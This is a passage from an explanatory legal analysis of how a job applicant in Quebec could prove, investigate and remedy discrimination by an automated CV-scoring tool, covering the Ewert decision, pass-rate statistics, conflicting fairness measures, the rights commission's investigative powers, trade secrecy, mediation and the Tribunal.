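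### Ewert and the tools that no one had checked

Three years after deciding *Bombardier*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about actual scoring tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner serving two life sentences, is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used five psychological and actuarial tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results influenced his security classification, requests for escorted absences and parole recommendations.

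Ewert's objection would apply to many modern AI systems, although none of the five tools was one. Researchers had developed and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous populations, and he argued that no research confirmed that they worked for Indigenous people. An Indigenous prisoner could therefore get a high risk score that didn't reflect his actual risk.

At trial, a psychology professor, Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked differently to some degree for Indigenous people. He could not say whether the bias was subtle and tolerable or profound and intolerable. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave this little weight. A 2013 study had suggested that one of the tools, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, predicted reoffending by Indigenous people. Hart discounted the study, partly because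 the sample was small.

Ewert won under the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that a risk score can be a better or worse predictor but not accurate or inaccurate, and that the duty was about proper record-keeping. Seven of the nine judges held that the duty covered the scores, and that Ewert had to prove that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check them, not that they were wrong. The service had known of the concerns since 2000 but had done no research on these tools. Two judges dissented on this point, reading the duty as one to keep accurate records.

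His claims under the Canadian Charter failed. To show that using the tools was arbitrary and so violated section 7's guarantee of liberty and security, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to predicting risk. Uncertainty about their accuracy wasn't enough. His equality claim under section 15 failed for a reason closer to Mireille's case. The evidence established a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

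Ewert therefore failed to prove discrimination but won a declaration that the service had breached its statutory duty to check the tools. The declaration came 18 years after his first grievance and did not overturn any decision about him. To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

A private employer in Quebec has no duty worded quite that way. The nearest equivalent is probably section 11 of the private-sector Act, which requires a company to ensure that any personal information it uses to make a decision about someone is up to date and accurate. If a score counts as personal information, Mireille could borrow the reasoning in *Ewert* and argue that the retailer had to check whether the score meant anything. But that is a privacy claim, which she would take to the privacy regulator, and the statutes differ enough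 that a Quebec court could reject the analogy.

In a discrimination complaint, the lack of validation cannot replace proof that the tool disadvantages Black applicants. Once Mireille has proved that, the retailer has to justify the tool, and an employer that has never checked what the scores measure will find it hard to show that they measure an aptitude the job requires.

### What pass rates can prove

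Neither Latif nor Ewert had figures showing how the system affected people like them. Suppose the Commission obtains such figures from Mireille's retailer. In one hiring season, the tool scored 800 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants. An applicant "passes" if the score is high enough for the recruiter to open the file. 320 majority applicants (40%) and 56 minority applicants (28%) passed.

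The pass rates differ by 12 percentage points. Dividing them (28% ÷ 40%) gives a ratio of 0.70, which means a minority applicant had 70% of a majority applicant's chance of passing. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Section 10 contains no such threshold, so a ratio of 0.70 would be persuasive in Quebec but not conclusive by itself.

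The retailer's first reply might be that the gap is bad luck. A two-proportion test measures how plausible that is. It starts by assuming that both groups have the same underlying chance of passing. The best estimate of that chance is the overall pass rate, 376 out of 1,000, or 0.376. The test then works out how much the gap would typically vary by chance alone, a quantity called the standard error:

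√(0.376 × 0.624 × (1/800 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.038

The observed gap of 0.12 is about 3.1 times its standard error (z ≈ 3.1). If the underlying chances were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about two of every thousand hiring seasons. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap as significant when z is at least about 2, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

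With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates, z falls to about 1, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in three. (The same rates give 5.6 passes out of 20, but rounding to five or six gives much the same answer.) A very large pool makes even a trivial gap statistically significant. The bottom row of the table is an invented example that pools all of a vendor's clients.

| Applicants (majority / minority) | Pass rates | Ratio | Gap | z |
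|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 | 40% / 28% | 0.70 | 12 points | 3.1 |
| 80 / 20 | 40% / 28% | 0.70 | 12 points | 1.0 |
| 80,000 / 20,000 | 40% / 39% | 0.975 | 1 point | 2.6 |

So z combines the size of the gap with the amount of data, and a tribunal needs to see the ratio or the gap as well. A small employer could use a badly biased tool for years without producing a statistically significant result, and it would be a mistake to dismiss a complaint for that reason alone. The legal standard is whether discrimination is more likely than not, while the statistician's one-in-twenty threshold refers to how often chance would produce such a gap if there were no bias. For the same reason, a z of 3.1 does not mean that the probability of discrimination is 99.8%. A weak statistical result can still help a complainant who has other evidence.

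The retailer might also object that the Commission tested many grounds until it found a significant result. Fourteen independent tests of a fair tool, one for each prohibited ground, would have about an even chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual threshold. But Mireille named her ground before anyone analyzed the data, and a z of 3.1 would still be significant after the standard correction for fourteen tests.

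A gap that is not due to chance can still have an innocent explanation. Suppose the retailer was filling two kinds of job, and the tool passed half the applicants for one and a quarter of the applicants for the other, whatever their group. If 480 majority and 24 minority applicants applied for the easier job, and everyone else for the harder one, the tool would still pass 320 majority and 56 minority applicants. It would have treated the groups alike within each job, and the gap would arise entirely because a larger share of majority applicants applied for the easier one. The Commission would therefore want results broken down by job, and perhaps by experience as well.

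Adjusting for differences between applicants can go too far. If the retailer asks to compare only applicants with the same postal code, kind of diploma and voluntary work, the gap may vanish because it arose through those inputs. Whether to adjust for a feature depends on whether the job requires it, which is as much a legal question as a statistical one.

Even flawless statistics show only the tool's effect on a group. Most of the 144 minority applicants who failed would also have failed at the majority's pass rate, and the totals don't show which ones would have passed. The figures are still the kind of evidence that Latif lacked, because they come from the process that rejected Mireille. But she also needs evidence that connects them to her own refusal, and the obvious place to look is the inputs to her score.

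### Proxies as evidence of a connection

Proxies such as postal codes are not themselves prohibited grounds, so Mireille has to prove both that the tool penalised a proxy and that the proxy is connected with a prohibited ground.

Re-scoring her CV could prove the penalty. Suppose that the cut-off is 65 and she scored 61. An expert replaces her diploma from Port-au-Prince with an equivalent one from Montreal, changes nothing else, and the score rises to 64. When the expert also changes her postal code, the score rises to 66 and she passes. That would be the kind of tangible evidence about her own refusal that the court found missing in *Bombardier*. The diploma's connection with origin is obvious, since most people with a diploma from Port-au-Prince are of Haitian origin.

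Discrimination through postal codes is harder to prove. Suppose that 30% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants live in certain districts, and that the tool takes five points off anyone from there. Minority applicants lose 1.5 points on average and majority applicants 0.5. The retailer will point out that majority applicants from those districts lose five points too. That doesn't fully answer the claim, because the connection between the protected ground and the lost points doesn't have to be exclusive, but an average difference of one point is weak evidence by itself. It becomes more convincing if several other inputs also lower minority applicants' scores more, or if their overall pass rate is clearly lower.

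Re-scoring can also weaken a complainant's case. If Mireille had scored 40, the same changes would have brought her to 45, and she would still have failed. She could argue that her origin contributed to the score, since a prohibited ground need only contribute to the decision. The retailer would reply that the decision was the refusal to open her file, and that her origin made no difference to it. Her argument seems weaker in that case, at least for a claim that she lost a real chance of the job.

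A proxy may also be a legitimate requirement. Years of experience are associated with age, so a tool that rewards experience will favour older applicants. A young complainant could prove this connection and still lose under section 20 if the job requires the experience. An employer would find it harder to defend a tool that penalizes applicants for volunteering at a Haitian community association.

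### When fairness measures disagree

The vendor may honestly present its own statistics showing that the tool is fair, because there are several reasonable ways to measure fairness and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose we know which applicants would do the job well, and call them qualified. The following figures add up to the same 320 and 56 passes as before.

| | Majority | Minority |
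|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 280 (70%) | 42 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 40 (10%) | 14 (10%) |
| All applicants who pass | 320 (40%) | 56 (28%) |
| Share of passing applicants who are qualified | 87.5% | 75% |

The vendor can truthfully say that qualified applicants are equally likely to pass whichever group they belong to, and that the same is true of unqualified applicants. Mireille can also truthfully say that minority applicants pass only 70% as often as majority applicants. A recruiter might add that a pass is weaker evidence that a minority applicant is qualified, since a quarter of the minority applicants who pass are unqualified, compared with an eighth in the majority.

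Better engineering does not necessarily remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people who pass, and *f* the share of unqualified people who pass. The share of passing applicants who are qualified is then

*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, this share has to differ too, unless the tool passes no unqualified people or no qualified ones. Here *b* is 0.5 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority.

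Correcting one measure can make another worse. Equalising the pass rates at 40% would mean passing 80 minority applicants, 24 more than now. Only 18 of the minority applicants who now fail are qualified, so at least six of those 24 would be unqualified, and the two groups would no longer have equal error rates. Suppose instead that a pass had to be equally reliable in both groups. If the tool still passed 42 qualified minority applicants, it could pass only six unqualified ones, which would lower the minority pass rate to 24% and widen the gap between the groups from 12 points to 16. Even a tool that made no errors would pass 30% of minority applicants and 50% of the other group, because those are the shares who are qualified.

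Section 10 does not specify which measure counts. Because it concerns effects, the pass rates seem the natural starting point for a prima facie case, and equal error rates fit better as part of the retailer's justification under section 20. On that view, the vendor's figures would not defeat Mireille's complaint at the outset, but they could still help the retailer win. A tribunal might instead treat equal error rates as a reason to doubt any connection with race, so a complainant would do well to prepare for both arguments.

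The best answer may be to question who counted as qualified. If the vendor took that label from past recruiters' decisions, it may have tested the tool against labels that reflect the same prejudice the complaint is about. Suppose that 100 of the 200 minority applicants were qualified, the same proportion as in the majority, but recruiters had labelled only 60 of them as qualified. If the tool passed 42 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40, it passed 46% of the qualified minority applicants, compared with 70% of the qualified majority applicants. The vendor's report would still show 70% for both groups.

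## Investigating a system whose workings are hidden

The retailer and the vendor hold the records that could prove Mireille's case, and she cannot force either of them to hand anything over. The Commission's investigators can, but their power comes from a statute written for public inquiries, so it suits witnesses and documents better than software.

### What investigators can demand

Section 71 of the Quebec Charter provides for a "non-adversary investigation", in the English wording on the legal research site CAIJ. The investigator looks for evidence herself rather than simply choosing between the two sides' versions. Section 78 covers situations that come to light during the investigation as well as those in the complaint, so an investigator who starts with Mireille's rejection can also examine how the tool treated everyone else.

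Section 68, in the French text on Légis Québec, gives the Commission's members, staff and agents the powers of public inquiry commissioners, except the power to order imprisonment. The *Act respecting public inquiry commissions* ("the inquiries Act"), published by the Québec Official Publisher, lists those powers. Section 9 lets an investigator summon anyone whose evidence may be material, question them under oath, and order them to produce "books, papers, deeds and writings" that seem necessary to find the truth. In Mireille's case, the investigator could question the recruiter, the manager who bought the tool and the vendor's engineers.

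The inquiries Act treats a witness who ignores a summons like someone who disobeys a court's subpoena. A person who refuses to hand over a document, or who refuses without just cause to answer, risks punishment for contempt. The Commission itself could presumably impose only a fine, and would have to ask a court for a harsher penalty. Obstructing an investigator is also an offence under section 134 of the Quebec Charter (English text published by Québec in 2006), and the Commission can prosecute it.

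Witnesses get some protection in return. CESIS, a Quebec public inquiry under the same Act, explains that prosecutors cannot use a witness's answers against her, except to prosecute her for perjury or for giving contradictory evidence. An engineer who admits that no one tested the tool for bias is therefore not giving prosecutors evidence to use against her. Her answer should still help Mireille, because a complaint to the Commission is not a prosecution.

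These powers probably cover logs and spreadsheets, since a 2001 Quebec statute on information technology treats information on any medium as a document. A trained model is harder to fit into a list of books and papers. It is a large file of numbers that an investigator can do little with unless she also has the software that runs it, and section 9 does not expressly oblige a company to run anything. She could instead ask the vendor what score Mireille would have received with a diploma from Montreal, but the vendor might reply that it doesn't know and has no duty to find out.

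The investigator probably can't go to the vendor's office and copy its servers. When Quebec held an inquiry into construction contracts, the legislature passed a special law, *An Act to confer certain powers of inspection and seizure* (Québec Official Publisher, 2012). Its explanatory notes describe the new powers as additional to those in the inquiries Act, which suggests that the inquiries Act alone does not allow searches. The Commission has to rely on the company to find the right files and hand them over.

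A summons also has little force against a vendor with no presence in Quebec. But section 9 covers whatever is in a person's "custody or control", and a retailer with a contractual right to its data arguably controls that data even if it is stored on a server in Virginia. If the contract gives the retailer no such right, the investigator can do little more than ask the vendor to provide the data voluntarily.

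### What Mireille could obtain by suing

Mireille could sue the retailer in the ordinary courts instead. Under Quebec civil procedure, each side has to disclose only what it means to rely on. A plaintiff who wants more has to ask for it, typically by questioning the company's representative before trial. The rules do not allow this questioning in smaller claims. A judge can order an outsider such as the vendor to produce a document, and can authorise an inspection before the lawsuit begins if evidence might disappear.

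These tools are about as strong as the Commission's, and Mireille would decide which questions to ask. But she would have to pay for a lawyer and an expert, and she would need to know to request records such as version histories and score logs.

Mireille can't combine the two routes, because section 77 of the Quebec Charter requires the Commission to stop acting for a victim who has sued on her own over the same facts. It usually makes sense to let the Commission investigate first, because section 85 entitles the victim to see her file if the case goes to the Tribunal and she takes part in it. Under the 2006 text, the Tribunal also has the powers of an inquiry, but section 95 of that text says no one can force the Commission's staff to testify about what they learned on the job. If an investigator re-scored Mireille's CV and the Commission then declined to take the case, she might need to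 pay an expert to repeat the test.

The investigator can stop when she thinks further searching would be futile or the evidence is insufficient, and she has to give her reasons in writing. With a scoring tool, she could easily stop too early. The retailer may truthfully reply that it has no information about how the tool works, so she needs to know that the vendor, or the retailer's own applicant database, may hold what she is looking for.

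### The records that matter, and why they may be missing

| Record | What it could show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The version of the model in use that day | How Mireille's score changes when an input changes | The vendor retrained the model and kept no copy |
| Her inputs, as the tool received them | Which parts of her CV the tool used, and whether it misread any | The retailer kept the CV but not the data the tool extracted from it |
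| Her score and everyone else's | How far she was from passing | The recruiter saw only a ranking, and the vendor deleted the scores |
| The cut-off | What score she needed | The recruiter simply stopped reading when she had enough candidates |
| Logs of which files the recruiter opened | Whether anyone looked at Mireille's CV or departed from the ranking | The system overwrites its logs after a few weeks |
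| Validation reports | Whether the scores predict good work, and whether anyone tested for bias | The vendor never did a study, or did one on another client's applicants |
| Pass rates by group | The tool's effect on Black applicants | No one recorded the applicants' race |

The model is probably the easiest of these to lose. A vendor may serve dozens of clients from one model and update it every month, without meaning to hide anything. Running Mireille's CV through the current version shows how the tool would treat her today. If her score has risen from 61 to 66, the vendor may have removed a bias, or the new version may give more weight to shop experience. If the diploma still lowers her score by three points, the result is more useful because it makes it more likely that the old version also penalised the diploma, but the vendor can say that the investigator tested the wrong model.

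The vendor might be able to rebuild the old version from its training data and code. But training often involves some randomness, such as in the order of the examples, so the copy may give slightly different scores. An applicant who scored four points below the cut-off needs a fairly exact copy.

The other applicants' data should last longer. The private-sector Act requires that information used for a decision be kept for at least a year, and this applies to each of the thousand applicants, not only to Mireille. So in principle, an investigator who acts within the year can reconstruct the whole applicant pool.

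The logs may be the only evidence of what the recruiter did with the scores. If they show that she opened 376 files and that these were exactly the 376 with the highest scores, the retailer will struggle to argue that she used her own judgment in choosing which files to open. If she skipped dozens of high scorers and opened some low ones, the link between Mireille's score and her rejection is weaker, and the investigator has to find out how the recruiter chose.

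Under section 81, the Commission can ask the Tribunal for an urgent order if it has reason to believe that evidence could be lost. A vendor's regular retraining schedule ought to be reason enough. The order could require the vendor to store a copy of the model and stop deleting logs, which costs little and reveals nothing to outsiders. Under the 2006 text, a single judge can hear the request on one clear day's notice, and anyone who disobeys the Tribunal risks a fine of up to $50,000.

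But only the Commission can start a case at the Tribunal, so Mireille cannot ask for the order herself at this stage. She can write to the retailer asking it to preserve the records, and on the day she files her complaint she can ask the Commission to send the same request. If the Commission waits until mediation has failed and an investigator is free, the model may have changed several times. A tribunal might hold it against a company that it deleted records after receiving such a letter, but routine deletion before anyone complained proves very little.

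### When no one recorded applicants' race

Retailers usually do not know the race of the job applicants they reject, because section 18.1 of the Quebec Charter generally forbids them to ask. This protects applicants from prejudiced recruiters, but it also leaves no record that could reveal racial discrimination by a hiring tool.

Equal-access programmes, which aim to increase the employment of under-represented groups, are an exception. The Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse supported 316 public bodies and 216 private companies in such programmes, according to its *Rapport d’activités et de gestion 2024-2025* (2025). If Mireille's retailer is one of them, it may have data on its employees' backgrounds. These data would show who got jobs, not whom the tool rejected, but they could still raise questions if employees' backgrounds differed greatly from those of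 applicants.

The Commission cannot simply take those data from its own files. Section 93, in the 2006 text, makes information that an employer volunteered for such a programme confidential and bars other uses without the employer's consent. It also preserves the power to compel the employer to produce the information, so the investigator can get it with a summons.

Otherwise, she could write to all the applicants and ask how they identify themselves. This would be the most direct method, but some would ignore the letter, and those who answered might differ from the rest. For example, if rejected Black applicants were more likely to reply than successful ones, the survey would exaggerate the gap.

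She could also estimate each applicant's group from their name and address, as American researchers and regulators have done with lending data. Errors in these estimates tend to hide discrimination. Suppose she uses this method on the earlier example of 800 majority and 200 minority applicants, whose true pass rates are 40% and 28%. It correctly identifies 70% of the minority applicants but mislabels 10% of the majority applicants as minority, and its mistakes are unrelated to the scores.

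| | Labelled majority | Labelled minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants | 720 | 80 |
| Minority applicants | 60 | 140 |
| Expected pass rate | 39.1% | 32.4% |

The apparent gap is only 6.7 points, a little over half the true one. The ratio of the pass rates rises from 0.70 to 0.83, and z falls from 3.1 to 1.8. Data from the same hiring season, which looked like strong evidence of discrimination, would now miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. An investigator who knows roughly how often the method errs can correct for this on average, but the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on real data.

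The method could be even less accurate in Montreal, because many people of Haitian origin have French names. Using addresses would help, but if the tool also penalises certain postal codes, the investigator would be sorting applicants by a feature that lowers their scores. White applicants in those districts would be counted as minority applicants, and their low scores could make the gap look larger than it is. The retailer's expert would certainly point this out.

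### Testing the tool from outside

An investigator can learn a lot without looking inside the model. The oldest technique is the paired test. Researchers send two applications that match in everything relevant to the job but differ in a sign of race or sex, then count which applicants are invited to interview. The Commission has experience with this method. *Mesurer la discrimination à l'embauche subie par les minorités racisées*, by its researcher Paul Eid (2012), reported a test with invented CVs in Greater Montreal. Applicants with names such as Tremblay or Bélanger were about 60% more likely to get an interview than equally qualified applicants with African, Arab or Latin American names.

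That study measured discrimination across many employers. Paired tests have trouble detecting small penalties at a single retailer that uses a scoring tool. Suppose that a Haitian diploma lowers a score by three points, and that the test CVs' scores would otherwise spread evenly over a 40-point range around the cut-off. The penalty changes the result only for CVs that would otherwise land within three points above the cut-off, or 7.5% of pairs. A tester who sends 20 pairs has about a 21% chance (0.925²⁰) of seeing no difference. With 200 pairs, she could expect about 15 in which only the applicant with the Montreal diploma passed, which would be hard to explain away. But that means sending 400 fake applications to a retailer that gets a thousand real ones, and someone would probably notice.

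Testers outside the company also see only the recruiter's final answer. A CV can pass the tool and still get no interview for some other reason, so a real penalty becomes harder to detect. If the investigator can see the scores, the first pair shows the three-point difference. She should therefore ask the vendor for a test account on a preserved copy of the model before considering fake applications. The inquiries Act allows "all such lawful means" of finding the truth, which seems broad enough to cover a test that the vendor agrees to. Whether the Act lets her insist on one is less clear.

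With a test account, the investigator can change one input at a time, as the expert did with Mireille's diploma and postal code. This shows cause and effect for a particular CV much more directly than pass rates do, but it can miss a penalty. Suppose the tool deducts five points once if an application contains a diploma from Haiti, voluntary work for a Haitian association, or both. Mireille's CV has both, so changing only one leaves her score the same, because the other still triggers the penalty. Her score rises only when the investigator changes both. Ten features with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations. A computer can score these quickly, but no one could submit them all through a live application portal.

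Some combinations of CV details make no sense, such as a Montreal diploma and a school record that puts the applicant in Port-au-Prince for the same years. A model may react oddly to such a CV, so the result is weak evidence of how it treats real people. The investigator also has to choose which changes leave the applicant equally qualified. The retailer might argue that a Haitian management course covered less Quebec employment law, and she would need some evidence about the two courses to answer.

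Many newer screening tools rely on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can assess a CV by following written instructions. Researchers can run many more tests on these models. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned qualifications and names suggesting a race and sex. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores than comparable white men. At a given cut-off score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

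In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the hiring instructions they gave language models more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be selective. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, did not reliably prevent this.

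The two studies used different models and instructions, so their results do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to draw conclusions about a particular retailer from the general research. An expert who cited only the first study would suggest that Mireille's tool probably treats Black men unfairly, and one who cited only the second would suggest the opposite. Neither opinion would satisfy *Bombardier*, which requires evidence about the actual decision. The second study also gives the investigator a reason to distrust a vendor's clean test report. If the vendor tested its model with a bare instruction, and the retailer added a page about its culture and asked for the top tenth of applicants, the investigator has to test the tool with the retailer's settings.

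Tools of this kind may also score the same CV slightly differently each time. If so, she has to score each version many times and compare the averages. If repeated scores of one CV vary by a couple of points, a three-point drop in a single comparison is weak evidence, but an average drop of three points over a hundred runs is strong evidence.

An outcome audit avoids most of these problems because it uses the scores the tool gave to real applicants. But it requires the missing data on race and a large enough pool of applicants. It also doesn't identify which input caused a gap in scores, so the investigator still has to re-score individual CVs.

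### Trade secrets and access to the code

The vendor will probably object that its model is a trade secret. Carpentier and St-Laurent raise this problem for credit scores, which affect a person's ability to make contracts with anyone who consults her file. They say trade secrecy protects the algorithms behind these scores, citing *C.P. c. Équifax*, a 2013 decision by Quebec's privacy regulator. They worry that someone who can't effectively contest wrong information in her file could lose rights without a fair hearing.

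The decision is older than Law 25, which now entitles people to the principal factors behind a fully automated decision. We can also infer little from it about investigators' powers. Even if a consumer has no right to a scoring formula, a public body that can summon witnesses may be able to demand it, and the inquiries Act contains no exception for trade secrets. The vendor could claim that secrecy is a "just cause" for not answering. That argument seems weak, because giving information to the Commission does not make it public. The Commission's staff and outside investigators swear an oath of secrecy, and under the 2006 text they commit an offence if they reveal what they learn without authorisation.

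Secrecy is a more serious problem at the Tribunal, where Mireille and her expert would want to see the evidence and answer the vendor's version of it. Section 121, in the 2006 text, lets the Tribunal restrict the disclosure of documents to protect a person's rights. The Tribunal could let an expert examine the model under conditions, and could leave the details out of its published judgment. The maximum fine for breaking such a restriction was $5,000, which might not reassure a company whose model is worth millions, but a jail term was also possible.

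The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. She wanted to know how the company had reached that result, but it invoked trade secrecy.

The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might. That is close to what an investigator learns by changing one input at a time. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it has to give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National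 law can't exclude access to such secrets as a general rule.

The judgment does not bind Quebec's courts. Its solution would still fit the Commission's procedure quite well, because the investigator could see everything and Mireille would get an explanation she could use.

In their 2020 brief, Carpentier and St-Laurent went a little further, agreeing with a proposal that oversight authorities should have access to the code of algorithms to check them. The proposal came from the privacy regulator's consultation paper, so the Commission was not exactly claiming this access for itself. The Commission added that the right to equality might require giving access to others too, including the people affected.

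The code may contain very little of what Mireille wants to know. In a tool trained on old applications, the code describes how to combine the inputs, but the weights learned in training determine how much a diploma from Port-au-Prince counts. Even a list of the weights can be almost impossible to interpret if the model combines thousands of them. A working copy that accepts test CVs is more useful and exposes less of the vendor's secret. Someone could imitate the model by submitting enough CVs and studying the results, but a few hundred tests by a sworn investigator pose a modest risk.

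Code is more useful to an investigator when people wrote the rules by hand. If a program rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year between jobs, she can find that line and ask who wrote it and why. The code also helps her check the vendor's claims about how the tool works, such as that it ignores postal codes.

### Who would examine the tool

The Commission has dealt with decision software at least once, when it investigated youth protection services in the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region under its separate mandate to protect children's rights. It published its conclusions in 2017. According to Carpentier and St-Laurent, the Commission established that a computerised decision aid must not replace the judgment of professionals.

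An investigator can apply that principle without examining any software, by asking staff what they did with the tool's output and comparing their answers with the files. This would be a good way to begin investigating Mireille's retailer. But the conclusion concerned professionals who have to assess a child's situation themselves, and it does not establish that recruiters must generally read every CV. A recruiter who uses her own judgment can also discriminate. To find out how the tool treats Black applicants, the Commission needs someone who can analyse data.

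The CDPDJ's strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 does not mention a technical unit. Its targets on AI concern an analysis, recommendations and an official position. The main technological project is a new system for managing the CDPDJ's information and performance, due by March 2029. The CDPDJ also promises an average of three days' training per employee each year. Some investigators may already have the statistical skills, but the others could not learn them in three days a year.

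Investigators also have many other cases. The Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse reported 948 new discrimination and harassment files in its 2024–25 annual report, up from 787 the year before. Nearly half of the complaints it received that year concerned disability, and a quarter concerned racism. Few investigators can spend weeks learning how one vendor's tool works, especially if they may never see it again.

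Section 62 lets the Commission appoint someone from outside its staff to investigate and report by a set date, and section 68 gives that person the same powers as a staff investigator. The Commission could appoint a statistician or computer scientist from a university, who could compel the vendor to produce records and would know which ones to ask for. The Commission would have to pay the expert and check that she had never worked for the vendor or a competitor.

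If the vendor supplies a working copy of the right model, the expert could score a thousand variations of Mireille's CV in an afternoon. Most of the time and money would probably go into establishing which version scored her, obtaining it, and finding out enough about the other applicants to compare their results.

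## Mediation, corrective measures and the Tribunal

The Commission offers mediation before it investigates. If Mireille and the retailer settle, no one has to prove how the tool works, so she may never need an expert. If they don't, the Complaints Committee can still propose corrective measures, or the Tribunal can issue an order.

### How mediation works

If both sides agree to mediation, the mediator meets each of them separately and then brings them together to draft an agreement, according to the CDPDJ's *Mediation* page. Mireille could bring a lawyer or a friend, but only to advise her. The mediator can't accept a term that is illegal, that someone hasn't freely agreed to, or that creates a power imbalance. The agreement binds both sides once they sign it.

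Agreements often combine a remedy for the complainant with a change in practice. After an employee at a municipal pool forbade a mother to breastfeed there, the city apologised in writing, paid her moral damages and promised to remind all its employees that mothers may breastfeed in its facilities. In a case closer to Mireille's, a woman turned down by an employer in a mostly male line of work got the job through mediation.

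The Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse reported one mediation that led to a change in software. A transport company had refused a disabled customer's guide dog, and it agreed to add an option to its mobile app that lets customers with an assistance dog identify themselves and get a compatible driver. It also agreed to change its internal rules and to let people mention a particular need when they phone. Its staff took a course from the Commission, and the company signed a joint press release with the organisation that had supported the complainant.

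Adding an option to an app is much easier than replacing a scoring model. Customers can also tell whether the option works by whether the driver who arrives takes the dog. But if the retailer promised Mireille that the tool would no longer penalise Haitian diplomas, later applicants could not tell from a rejection email whether it had kept that promise.

Section 94 of the Quebec Charter, in the Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Droits et libertés de la personne* (2024), forbids anyone to reveal what the parties say or write during negotiations, even in court, unless the parties consent. A vendor's engineer may therefore speak more freely about the model. But if she admits that a Haitian diploma lowers scores and the talks then fail, the investigator has to establish that fact from other evidence. Logs and test reports that existed before the talks presumably remain available to the investigator,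 since otherwise a company could shield any document by bringing it to a meeting.

### Whether Mireille should settle

Mireille could reach a quick settlement while the retailer is still hiring. She would not have to prove a connection with her origin, and the retailer could offer her an interview without admitting anything. The vendor, if willing, could also sign and promise things a judge might hesitate to order, such as a two-year test account for a university lab.

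However, Mireille would be negotiating with less information than the retailer. The investigator has not yet collected any records, so she doesn't know whether she missed the cut-off by four points or by 25, while the retailer can look up her score. She could agree to talk only if the retailer discloses her score and the vendor keeps a copy of the model. She can also wait, because the parties can settle at any time during the investigation.

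Other applicants lose more from a settlement than the complainant does. A mediator makes no finding of discrimination, and the agreement sets no precedent. In the earlier example, 143 other minority applicants failed in the same hiring season, and they would learn nothing from a confidential agreement. The vendor's other clients could keep using the same model.

The vendor also has a reason to settle the strongest complaints first. Paying one applicant a few thousand dollars is cheaper than risking a judgment that could worry dozens of clients. The cases that reach the Tribunal may then be the weaker ones, and repeated dismissals would make the tools look better than they are.

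Mireille would probably benefit more from an interview next month than from a judgment much later, and it would be unfair to expect her to litigate for everyone else. The joint press release in the guide-dog case suggests that a settlement can partly help others if the parties agree to make the problem and its solution public. The Commission could also investigate the tool on its own initiative, although it could not use what the parties said in mediation.

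### Corrective measures

If the Complaints Committee finds the evidence sufficient, it can propose corrective measures, some of which are listed in section 79: admitting that a right was violated, ending the practice, performing some act, and paying compensation or punitive damages. The Committee has to consider the public interest as well as Mireille's, so it could propose that the retailer pay her and have the tool tested.

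The threshold for evidence is lower at this step than at the Tribunal. According to *Représentation judiciaire* (Vizkelety, 2006), a policy document that the Commission adopted, the Commission checks whether the evidence reasonably justifies proceeding to the next stage. The estimated pass rates in the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.83 and a z of 1.8, would be weak evidence at trial, but together with a re-scored CV they might well be enough for the Committee.

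The CDPDJ's *Directive relative aux règles* (2016) describes the finding as a discretionary administrative decision that does not rule on whether anyone violated a right. The retailer can therefore accept the measures and still maintain that the tool is fair, unless they include an admission.

A respondent can refuse the measures the Commission proposes, since they are not binding. If the Commission then goes to court, section 80 lets it ask for whatever redress it considers adequate at that point, even if this differs from its original proposal. That should make a sensible respondent hesitate to refuse a modest proposal.

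The Quebec Charter also provides for arbitration. If a settlement is impossible, the Commission must propose arbitration again, and if both sides agree, a single arbitrator with human rights experience decides the dispute. Section 62 does not require the arbitrator to have knowledge of software. An arbitrator could give Mireille a binding decision without a public trial, but other applicants would learn no more from it than from a private settlement.

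### Who can go to the Tribunal

If the Commission finds the evidence sufficient but won't represent Mireille, she can take its place at the Tribunal within the 90 days allowed. Under section 84, her case then has the same effects as one brought by the Commission. Éducaloi adds that an organisation defending the rights of certain groups can sometimes be the plaintiff.

Besides the lack of a new or complex legal issue, the CDPDJ says it may leave a complainant to go to the Tribunal alone because her case involves no systemic discrimination or requires no corrective measures in the public interest. It says it still suggests corrective measures to the respondent before closing the file. The CDPDJ might provide a lawyer for the first complaint about a CV-scoring tool but not for the tenth, if the Tribunal has settled the legal questions by then. Someone would still have to examine each new tool.

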